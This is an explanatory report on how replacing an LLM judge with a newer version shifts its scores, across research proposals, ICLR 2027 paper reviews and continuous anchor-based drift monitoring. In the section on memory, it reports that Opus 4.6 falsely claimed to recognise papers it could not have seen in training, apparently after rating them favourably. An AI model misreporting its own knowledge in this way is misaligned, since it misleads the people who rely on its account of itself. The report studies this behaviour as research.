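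The study proves the general case. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number, a rule that preserves order can convert every score. If the proportions between the weights change and the items are varied enough, some pair of items will switch order, and no such rule can convert both scores correctly. In practice nobody can observe z or w, so the researchers had to infer the kind of change from patterns in the scores.

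### What the new versions changed

The table shows average shifts, measured in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
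|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement between two runs, old and new version | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.34 and 0.76 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

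The clear shift towards leniency in Qwen shows that newer judges are not always stricter, but three replacements are too few to establish what usually happens.

Qwen's shift comes closest to a change of origin. The newer version is more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and on weak, middling and strong proposals. The older version scored clean proposals too low, so part of this leniency was a correction.

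Gemma's shift depended on the proposal. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of the pool with the lowest overall reviewer scores, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the top third. Its average shift on the pool could be zero, since the 95% interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. The researchers classify this as a change of order. A steeper g could also lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones, but then a rule based on the old scores would capture most of the change, and the best straight line captured almost none of it.

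The same replacement can therefore look stricter or slightly more lenient depending on which proposals the team kept in its anchor set. If half the set is weak and the rest is split evenly between middling and strong proposals, Gemma's three shifts average 0.24 stricter. If half is strong and the rest is split evenly between weak and middling proposals, they average 0.07 more lenient. An anchor set with many items chosen for their flaws is useful for checking whether a judge notices flaws, but it gives a poor estimate of how much everyday scores will move.

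A new judge that ranks the proposals differently can also rank them better. The new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team that rejected the new Gemma because its ranking had changed would have rejected the judge that agreed most closely with the reviewers.

### One score for 93% of the proposals

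The new Mistral had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, giving 93% of the pool the same score. This matters more than the rise in its average score.

The 59% in the table should be read with caution for the same reason. If 93% of 300 proposals share one score, only about 21 have a different one. The top 30% has 90 places, so at least 69 go to tied proposals chosen by the tie-breaking rule. Choosing all 90 at random would change about 70% of the selection. The study's comparison with repeated runs gives different figures, the 34% mentioned earlier for Mistral and 52% instead of 39% for Gemma. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures. Ties probably account for much of the difference for Mistral, and none of the percentages is precise.

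Nothing in the release notes suggested a problem. According to Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, which reproduces Mistral's description of the model, version 3.2 is a minor update that follows instructions better, repeats itself less and handles function calls more reliably. It should otherwise match or slightly improve on version 3.1.

A fault in the software that reads the replies could also produce identical scores. The researchers checked 252 replies and found that the software had read all of them. The replies were of ordinary length and did not get stuck repeating text.

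The model still seemed to take in the proposals. Its written justifications referred to the particular proposal, and any two of them shared on average only about 5% of their short phrases. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, the new version listed an average of 8.75 for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones. The old version had listed slightly more for the clean anchors than for the flawed ones. With 12 anchors in each group, this is weak evidence that the new version had become better at finding flaws, but together with the justifications it suggests that the problem was in converting an assessment into a score.

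The fault also depended on the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning increased the spread of the new version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still well below the old version's 0.94, which the rewording hardly changed. Changing the temperature made little difference. When the two versions scored 48 pieces of computer code, half of them with a bug, the new one was more lenient but separated good code from bad almost as well as the old one. Testing the new Mistral on code would therefore not have revealed its fault in scoring research proposals.

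### Whether the versions knew different things

Two versions may also disagree because one has more information about a proposal's subject. In that case, giving both the same information should bring their scores closer together. To test this, the researchers had a third model write short texts and added them to the prompt.

One text listed facts from the proposal without judging them, such as its four planned datasets. Another, called a defect certificate, listed weaknesses based on the reviewers' comments, for example that a method might lose its mathematical guarantees. Any extra text can change a judge's scores, so each text had a placebo. The placebo for the facts was a set of general statements about the research field, such as what reinforcement learning is. The placebo for the certificate was a certificate of similar length and tone written for a different proposal.

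Adding real facts to the prompt narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 standard deviations in Qwen and Gemma combined (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16), so most of the gap remained. Placebo facts narrowed it at least as much, which suggests that the small effect comes from having a list of statements in the prompt, whatever their content.

The certificates gave a less clear result. In an exploratory analysis of Qwen and Gemma, the certificates narrowed the gap by 0.21 standard deviations more than the placebos did. The researchers then fixed their analysis in advance, repeated the comparison with Mistral, and found no effect. But the 95% interval runs from −0.49 to 0.33, so the repeat doesn't rule out an effect as large as the first.

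The test is good evidence that missing facts about the proposals did not cause the gap. It can't show that the versions would still disagree if an expert pointed out every important flaw. The facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers identified, and the certificates covered about 29%.

The placebo certificates also showed that irrelevant criticism affected the new Qwen's scores less than the old Qwen's. When the researchers attached a certificate from another proposal to a clean proposal, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points on average and the new Qwen by only 0.30.

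Newer models may also have seen more of the original papers in training. The new Qwen could identify the source paper for 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the old one. The gap between versions was somewhat larger for proposals the model recognised, but these were also older and had better reviews, so the comparison can't show that recognition was the cause.

The justifications suggest that the formula is too simple, because it assumes that both versions assess a proposal in the same way and differ only in how they turn the assessments into a score. Another language model compared the old and new justifications for each proposal. Where the score had moved by at least one point, the substance of the justification was the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, but in only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these comparisons by hand, but if they are roughly right, the newer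 versions often found different flaws from the older ones.

### How far recalibration helped

The researchers had planned to correct for the gap by fitting a straight line from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors. The correction would count as a success if it removed at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it turned a shift of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it widened the gap from 0.06 to 0.74.

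The old Gemma had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to determine the slope of a line. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with a different kind of anchor, a baseline model that a judge compares all other models with. The best and worst baselines are the least informative, because nearly every comparison with them turns out the same way. Anchors for re-scoring should therefore cover the whole range of scores, including the middle.

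Ordinary proposals worked better than the constructed anchors. With 40 random proposals from the pool, the line typically removed 76% of Qwen's average gap. For Gemma, even 80 proposals were not enough in most attempts.

Correcting the average did little for individual proposals. Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of Qwen's item-by-item gaps only from 1.14 to 1.06 points, and Gemma's from 1.33 to 1.29. Two sets of measurements of Qwen's gaps correlated at only 0.25, so most of that spread was noise that no rule could remove. Gemma's correlated at 0.81, which means that the new version really did score particular proposals differently.

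Sunkavalli found similar shifts in the scoring of school essays. Across five pairs of judges, most of them an older and a newer version of the same model, the average score shifted towards leniency in two pairs and towards strictness in three. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points on the 1,000-point scale. For Nova Lite, the correction cut the share of essays that the judge failed but humans passed from 56% to 10%. But the judge now passed another 16% that humans failed, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

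### An audit of about 200 calls

Based on these results, the study proposes that a team test a new judge on stored anchors before using it. The audit takes about 200 calls, for example two runs of each version on 48 anchors. The anchors should include clean and flawed items from the same kind of work that the judge will score. The team then asks three questions in order:

1. **Has the new judge lost resolution?** If more than half of the anchors get the same score, or if the separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30, the team should withhold the new judge.
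2. **Has the order changed?** If the rank agreement between the versions is lower than the agreement of each version with itself, the team should have the new judge score the old items again, or keep the old judge.
3. **Has the origin moved?** If the versions disagree on more than 10% of the anchors about whether an item clears the pass mark, the team should recalibrate the old scores.

The first question needs both of its tests. When the researchers randomly varied the anchor set, the separation test alone caught the new Mistral only about half the time. The other test catches it easily, because 93% of the new Mistral's scores were the same value. For judges without such a fault, about 24 anchors were enough to reach the same verdict as the full audit, provided that the researchers deliberately chose both clean and flawed ones.

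If the answer to the second question is yes, the team may not need to re-score everything. A simulation with Qwen combined 80 to 150 new scores with adjusted old scores for the remaining proposals. The resulting top 30% had an F1 score of 0.90 to 0.94 against the top 30% from full re-scoring, where 1 means identical selections.

The researchers chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down formally only after they had seen much of the data. They then froze the thresholds for separation and for disagreement at the pass mark, and tested them on two pairs of judges that companies run on their own servers.

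| | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.45 stricter | 0.42 more lenient |
| Separation | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Disagreement at the pass mark | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Verdict | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |

For the GPT pair, the researchers checked the verdict on 220 proposals from the pool. Scores on these proposals shifted by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions disagreed at the pass mark on 33% of them. Recalibrating with the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. The anchors had overstated Gemma's shift, but they considerably understated GPT's. Six of the 48 anchors fell on different sides of the pass mark under the two versions. If only four had, the audit would have found nothing to correct. The researchers recommend a larger check on ordinary items whenever a result is this close to a threshold.

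Recalibration also didn't help a team that picks the top 30% of proposals, because a rule that preserves order can't change which proposals rank highest. Nobody checked the verdict on the pool for the DeepSeek pair.

These trials did not include the second question. On the anchors, rank agreement was 0.89 between two runs of GPT-5.4, 0.92 between two runs of GPT-5.5, and 0.85 between the two versions. A team that followed the three steps in order would have stopped at the second and re-scored its old items. The same is true of Qwen, which the study presents as mainly a change of origin. No replacement for which the researchers measured all three figures would have reached the third step.

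The second question is probably too sensitive, because even the smallest drop in agreement counts as a yes. A team could require a drop larger than chance would produce. After a drop that large, re-scoring is worth the effort if the team uses the scores to rank or select items, but recalibration may be good enough if it only applies a pass mark.

In Sunkavalli's results, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. A team should therefore decide on the smallest shift it needs to detect before it decides how many items to store for the audit.

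### An earlier audit of replaced judges

Yang and colleagues had already examined the effect of replacing a judge. Besides the MiniMax releases, they tested four sizes of an earlier Qwen generation, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on data with human labels. Accuracy improved reliably only between the smallest model and the next, rising from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. On PandaLM, a broader set of pairs, the largest model was no more accurate than the smallest.

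Their main measure was how often a judge picked the answer that people preferred. A judge that only picks the better of two answers gives no scores that could all shift up or down, and its accuracy can stay the same while many of its verdicts change. The MiniMax releases could therefore show no significant difference even though the newer study found that different versions of Qwen and Gemma ranked the proposals very differently.

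Yang and colleagues also tested whether a jury makes a judge more reliable. They ran the smallest Qwen model five times on each LLMBar pair and took the majority vote. Accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent mistakes. Repeated runs reduce the noise in an audit, but they can't correct a judge that consistently weighs the criteria differently from its predecessor.

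In both studies, a judge's performance on one kind of material was a poor predictor of its performance on another. In the earlier audit, a different model came first on each of the three sets of paired answers. In the newer study, Qwen's shift towards leniency on research proposals almost disappeared on code. A team that uses one judge for several tasks therefore needs a separate anchor set for each task.

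## Successive models reviewing the same conference papers

The three replaced judges had downloadable weights, and they scored research plans from papers that had already been through peer review. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on papers still under review. The models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, before anyone knew which would be accepted. Every version of a model read the same papers, so a difference between versions directly measures the verifier part of the two-way split.

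### Twenty models and one review form

Each model received the main text of a paper, without the authors' names, the references or the appendix, and filled in ICLR's review form, where the possible ratings are 1 (clear rejection), 2 (weak rejection), 3 (weak acceptance) and 4 (clear acceptance). The prompt included instructions to rate like a typical ICLR reviewer, without inflating or deflating scores. Guo's main measure is the accept share, the percentage of papers that a model rates 3 or 4.

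The models gave a 1 or a 4, the ends of the scale, in 2 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 12 of 72. For a finer measure, Guo asked each model after its review to estimate the paper's percentile among all ICLR 2027 submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest.

All twenty models reviewed a main sample of 24 submissions, eight from each of three bands of human ratings. Some models also reviewed a second batch of up to 119 papers and a random sample. The table shows the main-sample results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The last column is the rank correlation between a model's percentiles and the average rating from three human reviewers.

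| | Released in 2026 | Accept share | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 0.45 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 0.51 |
| Opus 5 | July | 17% | 0.52 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 0.43 |
| Human reviews | | 31% | |

The share of papers accepted fell from 82% to 12% in less than eight months, with large drops at Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. The other two changes between versions were small enough to be chance. Human reviewers accepted 31%. The oldest and newest versions' rankings of the papers matched the human ratings about equally well, although a sample of 24 papers would reveal only a large difference.

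The accept share changed just as much between Google's models, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (early September) to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen (November).

Random variation can't explain changes of this size. When Guo ran the two Opus versions again, only one paper crossed the line between 2 and 3 for each version. Five papers crossed it when he reran the older Gemini version and three when he reran the newer one, but these papers moved in both directions. Between the two Gemini versions, 17 of 24 papers moved down and none moved up.

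### The registered tests

A sample of 24 papers can be unusual, so Guo repeated the comparison on randomly drawn submissions. Before the models reviewed the new papers, Guo wrote a plan for the test that required a fall of at least 25 points. A timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain shows when the plan existed.

Guo had usable reviews from both Opus versions for 183 random submissions. The accept share fell from 62% to 10%, a drop of 52 points (95% interval 45 to 58). On 60 random submissions, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a drop of 53 points (40 to 65). No paper moved up in either comparison. Seventeen of the 200 papers intended for the Opus test are missing, mostly because Opus 4.6 reported recognising them. Even if every missing review had gone against the finding, the drop would have been 44 points.

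Among all active submissions with three reviews, about 23% of human ratings were a 3 or a 4. Compared with that share, Opus 4.6 was far too lenient and Opus 5.5 somewhat too strict. The comparison is approximate because the random sample contains only papers that were also on the preprint server arXiv, which differ from the rest in ratings and subject areas.

A more explicit instruction didn't help. Guo told the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or a 4, but the two Opus versions still differed by 79 points. A model that is given one paper at a time can't fill a quota. It has to estimate where the top 30% begins, and the two versions set that cutoff differently.

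OpenAI's models changed less. The accept share of the Sol models rose from 17% to 29% between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which could be chance, and then fell to 4% with GPT-6.1. Two versions of the smaller Terra model both had 8%, and two versions of Luna both had 0%. These models were already strict, so their accept shares could not fall much further.

A judge can also change while its accept share stays the same. Both Luna versions rejected every paper, but their percentiles had a rank correlation of only 0.10, so they put the papers in almost unrelated orders. Some of this difference may be noise, but Guo's repeated runs covered other models, so they don't show how much.

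### What survived of the ranking

On 57 papers from the second batch, the accept share fell from 58% with Opus 4.6 to 14% with Opus 5.5, while the two versions' percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73. Papers that Opus 4.6 ranked high were therefore usually ranked high by Opus 5.5 too. In the previous section's terms, the origin changed a lot and the order changed less. On the main sample, two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why the versions' rankings differed.

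The percentiles also show that the meaning of a 3 rating changed. On the main sample, Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, and Opus 5.5 to those above about the 52nd. Opus 5.5 also placed the same papers lower, at a median percentile of 45 instead of 55. Both changes reduced the accept share. With Gemini, the cut-off hardly moved, from about the 60th to the 62nd percentile, but the median fell from 75 to 56.5.

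A conference therefore couldn't solve the problem by replacing "rated at least 3" with "above the 60th percentile", because the percentile is only the model's own estimate. The share of the main sample passing that cutoff would have fallen from more than half with the old Gemini to less than half with the new one.

A cut-off set separately for each version works better. Guo selected the top 30% of the second batch by each version's own percentiles. The two Opus versions' selections, 17 of 56 papers each, had about 12 papers in common, compared with 5 expected by chance. The Gemini versions' selections, 18 of 60 each, had 13 in common. When rejections are counted too, the Opus versions agreed on 46 or 47 of the 56 papers, compared with 32 when the ratings were used.

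But the new cut-offs didn't clearly bring the verdicts closer to the human ratings. They changed balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and on weak papers, by between −0.07 and +0.03, and every interval included zero. About 5 of the 17 places still depended on the version. The method also needs the new version to score a whole batch of papers, so a team can't derive the new cut-off from its old scores.

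In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on earlier ICLR papers. The model rejected far more papers than it accepted by its default standard, but its ratings ranked the papers fairly well. The researchers then chose a new cut-off using a small sample of papers with known decisions, which generally made the commercial models they tested more accurate.

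### Who wrote the critique, and who rated it

Opus 5.5 might accept fewer papers because it finds more serious faults or because it gives lower ratings for the same faults. To separate these possibilities, Guo used cross-scoring, which divides a review into writing a critique and turning it into a rating. Each version then rates papers using critiques written by another version.

Guo first took the reviews that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written of the same 79 papers and removed the scores, along with any sentence about acceptance or rejection. Each version then read all the stripped critiques, its own and the other version's, in new sessions and without the papers. For each critique, it gave the rating that the text supported. Combining Guo's figures for the main sample and the second batch gives these accept shares:

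| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques written by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
| Critiques written by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

The effect of the critique is the difference between the rows, −28 points if Opus 4.6 does the rating and −42 if Opus 5.5 does. As in the chatbot example, the two ways of splitting the change give different answers, and Guo takes the average, −35. The effect of the scorer is the difference between the columns, +21 points on the old critiques and +7 on the new ones, or +14 on average, which means the newer version was more lenient on the same text.

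These two effects explain the change from 28% to 7%, which is what happens when each version rates its own critiques. But in the original reviews, the accept share had fallen from 65% to 14%. Opus 4.6 had therefore rated papers much more favourably than its own criticism seemed to justify, by 65 − 28 = 37 points. For Opus 5.5 the difference was only 14 − 7 = 7 points. Guo calls the change in this difference, 7 − 37 = −30, the verdict term. Together, the three terms make up the whole fall:

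critique (−35) + scorer (+14) + verdict (−30) = −51 points

A reviewer who has read a paper knows things that are not in the critique, such as how convincing the main experiment is, so Opus 4.6 did not necessarily ignore its own criticism. Guo therefore repeated the exchange on 22 papers and let the scorer read each paper as well.

| Opus, 22 papers | Scorer sees only the critique | Scorer also sees the paper |
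|---|---|---|
| Critique | −47 | −36 |
| Scorer | +17 | −14 |
| Verdict | −39 | −18 |
| Total, apart from rounding | −68 | −68 |

When Opus 4.6 scored papers from its own critiques, it accepted 64% with the paper in view and 36% without it, compared with 82% in its original reviews. The missing paper thus accounts for about 60% of the apparent mismatch between its criticism and its ratings. Including the paper also changes the sign of the scorer term, making Opus 5.5 the stricter of the two. Whether the newer version is stricter about the same faults therefore depends on what else the scorer can read.

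The critique term is more robust. It stayed large when the rater could see the paper, and it was again −35 on the 79 papers when the rater was GPT-6.1 Sol, which had written none of the critiques. Part of the effect comes from tone. Guo had another model rewrite the critiques in neutral language, keeping every technical point but removing words such as "serious" or "excellent", and the effect shrank to −24. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from which points the two model versions raise. This fits the earlier finding on research proposals, where newer judges often gave different reasons for their scores. Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%.

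The newer version's objections seem to be mostly grounded in the papers. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed in critiques of 30 papers against the papers' text and marked between 83% and 87% of them as supported. It marked slightly fewer claims as contradicted for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 4.6, but the difference could be due to chance. This check also relied on a language model, and a correct objection can still be a poor reason to reject a paper.

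The other two pairs show that the explanation differs between providers. In Gemini's fall of 71 points, the critique accounts for 51, the verdict for 21 and the scorer for almost nothing. In the fall of 25 points from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the critique accounts for 4 points if the scorer isn't given the paper and 21 if it is. That fall is a difference of six papers, so the split is very uncertain.

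Cross-scoring also shows that a new judge needs to read the original items, even if having it rate the old judge's stored critiques instead would save money. Opus 5.5 would have accepted 49% of these 79 papers based on the old critiques, but it accepted 14% when it read the papers itself.

### When the judge may remember the item

The new Qwen recognised some of the papers behind its research proposals, and a model that saw an old paper in training may also have learned its outcome. Guo tested recognition by giving models only the titles of 60 papers from ICLR 2026, whose outcomes are public. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named the first author of 27, all correctly. It recognised none of 20 invented titles. Opus 4.6 recognised only one of the 60 real titles. If a team compared these two versions as judges on last year's papers, Opus 5.5 would recognise many of the papers and Opus 4.6 almost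 none.

It is much less clear whether memory changes the verdict. Opus 5.5 stated in 14 of its reviews of decided papers that it recognised the paper. It accepted 5 of these, the number its verdicts on similar papers would predict. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 also recognised many of their test papers. But after adjusting for its tendency to answer "accept", they found that the decisions it claimed to recall were correct no more often than chance. It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised than on others.

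Opus 4.6 behaved differently. It claimed to recognise 11 decided papers and accepted all of them, when about 5 acceptances would have been normal. ICLR had rejected three of the 11, and another had been withdrawn. But the model had recognised none of these papers when Guo asked about them separately. It also claimed to recognise 19 submissions to ICLR 2027 that first appeared on arXiv at least three months after its own release, so it can't have seen them in training. The rating came first on the form and the question about recognition came last. Plausibly, a favourable assessment of a paper led the model to claim to recognise it, rather than the other way round.

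This complicates the precaution of leaving out recognised items. Guo's breakdown by decision implies that the Opus versions differed by about 28 points on the 39 decided papers that both reviewed. Leaving out every paper that either version claimed to recognise reduces the difference to 14 points, largely because this removes papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted. A team should therefore test for memory in a separate session, using only the title, before the judge reviews the paper.

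Even 28 points is well below the 52 on random new submissions. Three fifths of the decided papers in Guo's set had not been accepted, and Opus 4.6 already rejected most of those. All five models that reviewed both sets also placed the new submissions 9 to 20 percentile points higher than Guo's papers. Last year's papers would therefore have greatly understated the effect on this year's submissions, as the anchors did for GPT-5.5.

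Memory doesn't explain the main result, because the ICLR 2027 decisions didn't exist yet. The difference between the Opus versions was also about the same for submissions that appeared on arXiv before April 2026 (50 points), between April and June (44), and from July on (53), although the first group had only four papers.

### What the decisions can settle

None of this shows which version is right. On 99 to 119 papers from the second batch, the percentiles given by three newer models agreed with two human reviewers somewhat better than a third human did, but the difference could be close to zero. This result is encouraging for the models' rankings, but it doesn't show where to draw the line between acceptance and rejection.

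Guo has registered further tests against ICLR's decisions. One will check whether Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 rank the random submissions equally well, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model places a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. The versions count as equal if their AUCs differ by no more than 0.05. Another test will check whether separate cut-offs for each version bring the verdicts closer to ICLR's decisions. ICLR plans to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, so these tests can't have results before then.

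The evidence so far comes from one preprint by a single author. The fall in the accept share is large, consistent across samples and easy to check, since the preprint prints its prompts in full. The cross-scoring results rest on fewer papers and depend on how Guo stripped and presented the critiques. For Google's models, Guo could record only the name of the requested model, because the software didn't log which model had answered.

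The decisions will also be an imperfect standard. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and 2021, each would have rejected roughly half the papers the other accepted. From data of this kind, Konan and colleagues estimate very roughly that even an ideal predictor would be right about 80% of the time on an equal mix of accepted and rejected papers. If the two Opus versions match the decisions about equally well, they may be equally good judges, or the decisions may be too noisy to show which is better.

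## Continuous re-scoring of a human-labelled set

Guo chose which two versions to compare and gave both the same papers. A team that grades its product every day with a hosted judge may see its average score fall without knowing that the judge has changed. Li's system, published in June 2026, therefore monitors the product and the judge together. The judge continuously re-scores a small set of human-labelled items, and a fixed rule attributes each alarm to either the product or the judge.

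### Two streams

The first stream is the product's new outputs. A cheap judge scores all of them, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample (30% in Li's main set-up). The system combines the two sets of scores and raises a product alarm if quality falls for any combination of topic and rubric, where a rubric is a single quality such as helpfulness.

The second stream comes from an anchor set of 200 items that people have rated. After every five new outputs, the system picks an anchor at random and has the strong judge score it again. The anchors' text and human labels never change, so only a change in the judge, including its prompt and settings, can shift these scores.

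The strong judge also scores new outputs, so a change in the judge affects both streams:

| What changed | New outputs | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable | Stable |
| Product | Scores shift | Stable |
| Judge | Scores shift | Scores shift |
| Both | Scores shift | Scores shift |

A shift in the anchors' scores therefore suggests that the judge has changed. Stable scores are weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the system may not have re-scored enough anchors yet. The last two rows are identical, so the anchors can't show whether the product has changed as well.

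### Why repeated significance tests fail

If a team runs an ordinary significance test on the anchors each time a new score arrives, the risk of a false alarm grows with every test. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% risk. For normally distributed data, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a risk of 19% after 10 tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. The risk grows slowly because each test shares most of its data with the one before, but it never stops growing. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that it can reach 100% if there is no limit on the amount of data.

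Li tried a common version of this approach, a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchor scores, repeated after every new score. On simulated streams with 240 anchor scores and no change in the judge, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from another. The rolling window probably makes the problem worse because it discards old scores, so the test eventually runs on entirely new data and has another chance to raise a false alarm.

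A stricter threshold would help if the team knew how many tests it would run. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an example from 1974 in which a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten tests keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. That works for a clinical trial with a planned end, but a team may monitor its product for years.

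### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

In Li's alternative, a hypothetical gambler bets that the judge has changed, and the gambler's money measures the evidence for that change. For each anchor, the gap is the judge's score minus the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Li rescales the gap from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The baseline is the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set, so a judge that has always been more generous than the human raters has a higher baseline.

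The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. When the judge re-scores an anchor and the rescaled gap is g, the gambler's money is multiplied by

e = 1 + λ(baseline − g)

This bet wins if the judge has become stricter. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using the same formula with the sign of the bracket reversed. Each gambler must set the size of the bet, λ, before knowing the new score, and an upper limit on λ keeps the money from becoming negative. If the baseline is 0.5, the limit is 2.

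As long as the judge has not changed, g equals the baseline on average, so e averages 1 and the game is fair. A quantity that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed is called an e-value. The gambler's money after n anchor scores is the product of the e-values so far:

Wₙ = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

In a fair game, the expected value of this product stays at 1. Suppose the gambler plans to stop at 100 units. If the chance of reaching 100 were more than 1 in 100, the gambler would leave with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches b units is at most 1/b. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) relates this to gamblers' ruin, since a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital. The bound holds at every moment at once, as *Hypothesis testing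 with e-values* (2024) explains, so the team can check after each score without adding to the risk. A running total with this property is called an e-process.

With R rubrics and two directions, there are 2R gamblers. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at α, each gambler may have a risk of α/(2R), so the threshold is 2R/α. With five rubrics and α = 0.1, the threshold is 10/0.1 = 100.

Suppose the judge becomes stricter on one rubric and every rescaled gap falls by 0.05. Rescaling halves all differences, so this is a drop of 0.10 in the original scores. If λ is 1, each anchor score multiplies the money by 1.05, and the alarm sounds when

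1.05ⁿ ≥ 100, or n ≥ ln 100 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.4

The system therefore needs 95 anchor scores, which take 475 new outputs at a rate of one anchor in five.

This calculation ignores noise. Suppose half of the gaps are 0.25 below the baseline and half are 0.15 above it, which still averages 0.05 below. Each score then multiplies the gambler's money by either 1.25 or 0.85. One of each multiplies it by 1.0625, compared with 1.1025 for two scores without noise, so the alarm takes about 152 anchor scores, or 760 outputs. A larger bet can delay the alarm further. With λ = 2, it would take 49 scores without noise but about 190 with it. Li's system sets λ by dividing the past gaps' average deviation from the baseline by their average squared deviation, so it bets more when the deviations have been consistent.

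The chatbot team uses one overall grade, so its threshold would be only 2/0.1 = 20. Its judge became stricter by 6 points out of 100, which is 0.03 after rescaling. Without noise and with λ = 1, the alarm would go off after 102 anchor scores, or 510 new answers.

### The race between the two alarms

The product stream has its own e-processes and its own alarm. Li's system combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts:

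- **Judge:** The anchor alarm sounds, either before the product alarm or no more than W outputs after it.
- **Product:** The product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not follow within W outputs. (Li calls this verdict "system".)
- **None:** Neither alarm sounds.

The waiting period W is called the guard window. It is necessary because a changed judge can set off both alarms, and the product alarm may come first. The system wrongly blames the product if the anchors are more than W outputs too late:

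P(verdict "product" | judge changed) = P(T_product + W < T_anchor)

The two T's are the alarm times. A more sensitive product monitor makes this mistake more likely. If the strong judge scores more of the new outputs, its new standard shows up sooner as an apparent fall in quality, leaving less time to find the real cause by re-scoring the anchors. A team that improves its product monitoring therefore also has to re-score anchors more often or wait longer.

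### Tests on simulated streams

Li tested the system on two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 provided 1,498 answers from AI assistants, rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR provided 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, rated on four. The original strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each judge scored the items once, and Li then simulated streams of 1,200 outputs from the stored scores, with any change starting after output 300. There were three kinds of judge change:

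- **More lenient:** Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. Average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Stricter:** The same model received a new prompt, which told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower score in case of doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.
- **Synthetic:** Li subtracted 0.25 from the scores and added noise.

To simulate a product fault, Li filled one category with answers that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high. In HelpSteer2, this category was the helpfulness of creative writing.

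The table shows the verdicts on HelpSteer2 for the synthetic change with a guard window of 50 outputs. Each row covers 60 streams. With the larger anchor supply, the system had 200 anchors and re-scored one for every 5 outputs, and with the smaller supply, it had 50 anchors and re-scored one for every 20 outputs.

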